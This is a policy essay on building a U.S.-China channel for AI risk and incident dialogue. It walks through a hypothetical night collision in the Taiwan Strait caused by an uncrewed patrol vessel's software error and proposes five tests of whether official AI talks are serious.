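*Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue*, a paper by Godek and Elmgren for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), an American think tank, recommends a standing body that would agree on definitions, share information routinely, set procedures for reporting incidents and review incidents afterwards. Godek and Elmgren model it on the maritime consultations, partly because those cover a narrow subject and meet regularly. A coordinating group would oversee military and non-military subgroups, which would include technical officials and people from industry. For military AI operating in the physical world, the two sides would adapt their existing military channels.

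An earlier IAPS paper, Elmgren and Koh's *A U.S.-China Communication Channel on AI Incidents*, proposed an entirely civilian channel between the State Department and China's foreign ministry, each supported by a technical agency. Elmgren and Koh argued that political disputes disrupt military institutions more easily than civilian ones. They also pointed to the U.S. Nuclear Risk Reduction Center as a model, where a State Department official is in charge and a serving officer is traditionally the deputy. A similar arrangement for AI could get round the separation between Beijing's diplomats and its armed forces, but only if the PLA agreed to supply the deputy.

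### A collision near Taiwan

Kitsch Liao told VOA that concrete scenarios showing how AI errors could start or prolong a war are still lacking. He said people should do this "homework" before suffering terrible consequences (VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*). The following case is invented.

In a hypothetical case, an uncrewed American patrol vessel is crossing the Taiwan Strait at night, and nobody has steered it for six hours. At 2.10 a.m. its software mistakes a Chinese coast guard cutter for floating debris and holds course. The collision kills four Chinese sailors.

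The cutter's captain radios the vessel but gets no answer, because it has no crew and the collision has broken its link to the operator ashore. The 2014 rules of behaviour depend on crews being able to talk to each other. The captain reports an American ramming attack, and the PLA sends two warships.

By 2.30 the US Navy knows roughly what has happened and wants to tell the PLA. The military hotline requires 48 hours' notice, which is too slow. The AI incident channel might be quicker, but on 17 November EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reported that neither government had said who would staff it or what would happen after an alert. If economic officials run it, the alert starts at the Treasury and still has to reach the people who command ships. Under Godek and Elmgren's design, the military subgroup would already have named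 the people to call. An officer at US Indo-Pacific Command would ring the PLA's Eastern Theater Command, which is responsible for the strait, and the civilian coordinators would inform their own leaders.

The American officer follows Qi's short list of facts to exchange. The officer says the collision happened at 2.10 and involved one vessel. The navy thinks its software failed but is only moderately sure, and it has found no sign of outside interference. It has ordered its 11 other vessels of the same type in the region to stop. The order is the most useful fact to share because the PLA can watch the vessels stop. The officer does not say what made the software mistake a cutter for debris, because the PLA could use that information to disguise its warships.

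The call could go wrong in several places:

- **The threshold.** Elmgren and Koh would limit their channel to incidents that need an urgent, large-scale response and would leave out clearly hostile acts by states. Four deaths might not qualify, and Beijing might call the vessel's presence in the strait a hostile act in itself.
- **Authority.** The Chinese officer on duty may not have permission to answer, and senior officials may still be sorting out conflicting reports, as in 2001.
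- **Identity.** Software can imitate a voice, so the Chinese officer needs a way to confirm that the caller is genuine. Kahl proposes agreed protocols for this.
- **Truth.** If the navy finds the next day that the cause was different, its correction may look like proof that it lied.
- **Secrets on both sides.** The PLA may have been jamming satellite navigation in the area. A Chinese officer who admitted this would reveal an operation, and an American who asked about it would reveal that jamming might work.
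- **Politics.** Beijing may refuse the call to show anger over Taiwan.

If the call failed, officers from both sides could still compare the ships' recorded tracks at the next maritime meeting. They could also agree that uncrewed vessels must carry distinctive lights, keep a minimum distance and have an operator who answers the radio. Each side could check at sea that the other was following these rules, without seeing any code.

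If a Chinese vessel had hit an American destroyer, Washington would need the same things from Beijing. A Chinese officer would have to admit within an hour that a PLA system had failed, even though officers have learned from a purge to hide bad news.

A military accident is easier to report than an incident at an AI company, because navies usually find out quickly when they lose a ship. Paul Triolo told VOA that both governments would first need to make AI companies report serious incidents at home. Even after a military accident, someone must still decide to call the other side, and Asia Society found that no single American institution is clearly responsible for diplomacy with China on reducing AI risks, and that Beijing has a similar problem. *Before the first AI crisis* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026) argues for a habit of talking before anything goes wrong, which would at least mean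 that the officers on both ends of the call had spoken before.

### Five tests of serious talks

**Military officials attend.** The simplest test is whether both delegations include officers or defence officials responsible for the forces concerned. On the public record, no AI meeting has passed it yet. In 2024 Beijing seemed to treat the AI talks like its past climate talks with Washington, as a way to steady relations, according to Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit*. A single appearance could be for show, so it would be more convincing if the same officers came back and brought people who test weapons.

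Both governments should publish the same sentence, and it should refer to armed forces. The Lima statement meets both conditions, but the Shenzhen understanding doesn't.

Agreed definitions would be one sign that both governments are serious about the talks. For an incident channel, the minimum would be a shared description of what counts as an incident, with examples from military operations. The Brookings and Tsinghua glossaries could serve as drafts, but they are parallel lists written by scholars. A government that wanted only the credit for holding talks would have little reason to do this dull work, so doing it would be better evidence than the modest content suggests.

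If officials used the channel to report a real accident, gave information that embarrassed their own side and received a useful answer, that would be much stronger evidence that the channel works than a successful test call. Outsiders might never hear of it, because both governments could prefer to keep a successful call quiet. A publicly refused call is therefore strong evidence that the channel has failed, but the lack of a reported call is only weak evidence of failure.

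**One test is whether the talks survive a political crisis.** The Brookings-Tsinghua dialogue continued through the freeze of 2022 and 2023, but this is weak evidence about official talks, because governments lose little by letting scholars meet. Official talks would pass if a scheduled military AI meeting went ahead soon after an American arms sale to Taiwan, or after a scandal that made Washington want to cancel. This test takes the longest because its result is unknown until a crisis occurs.
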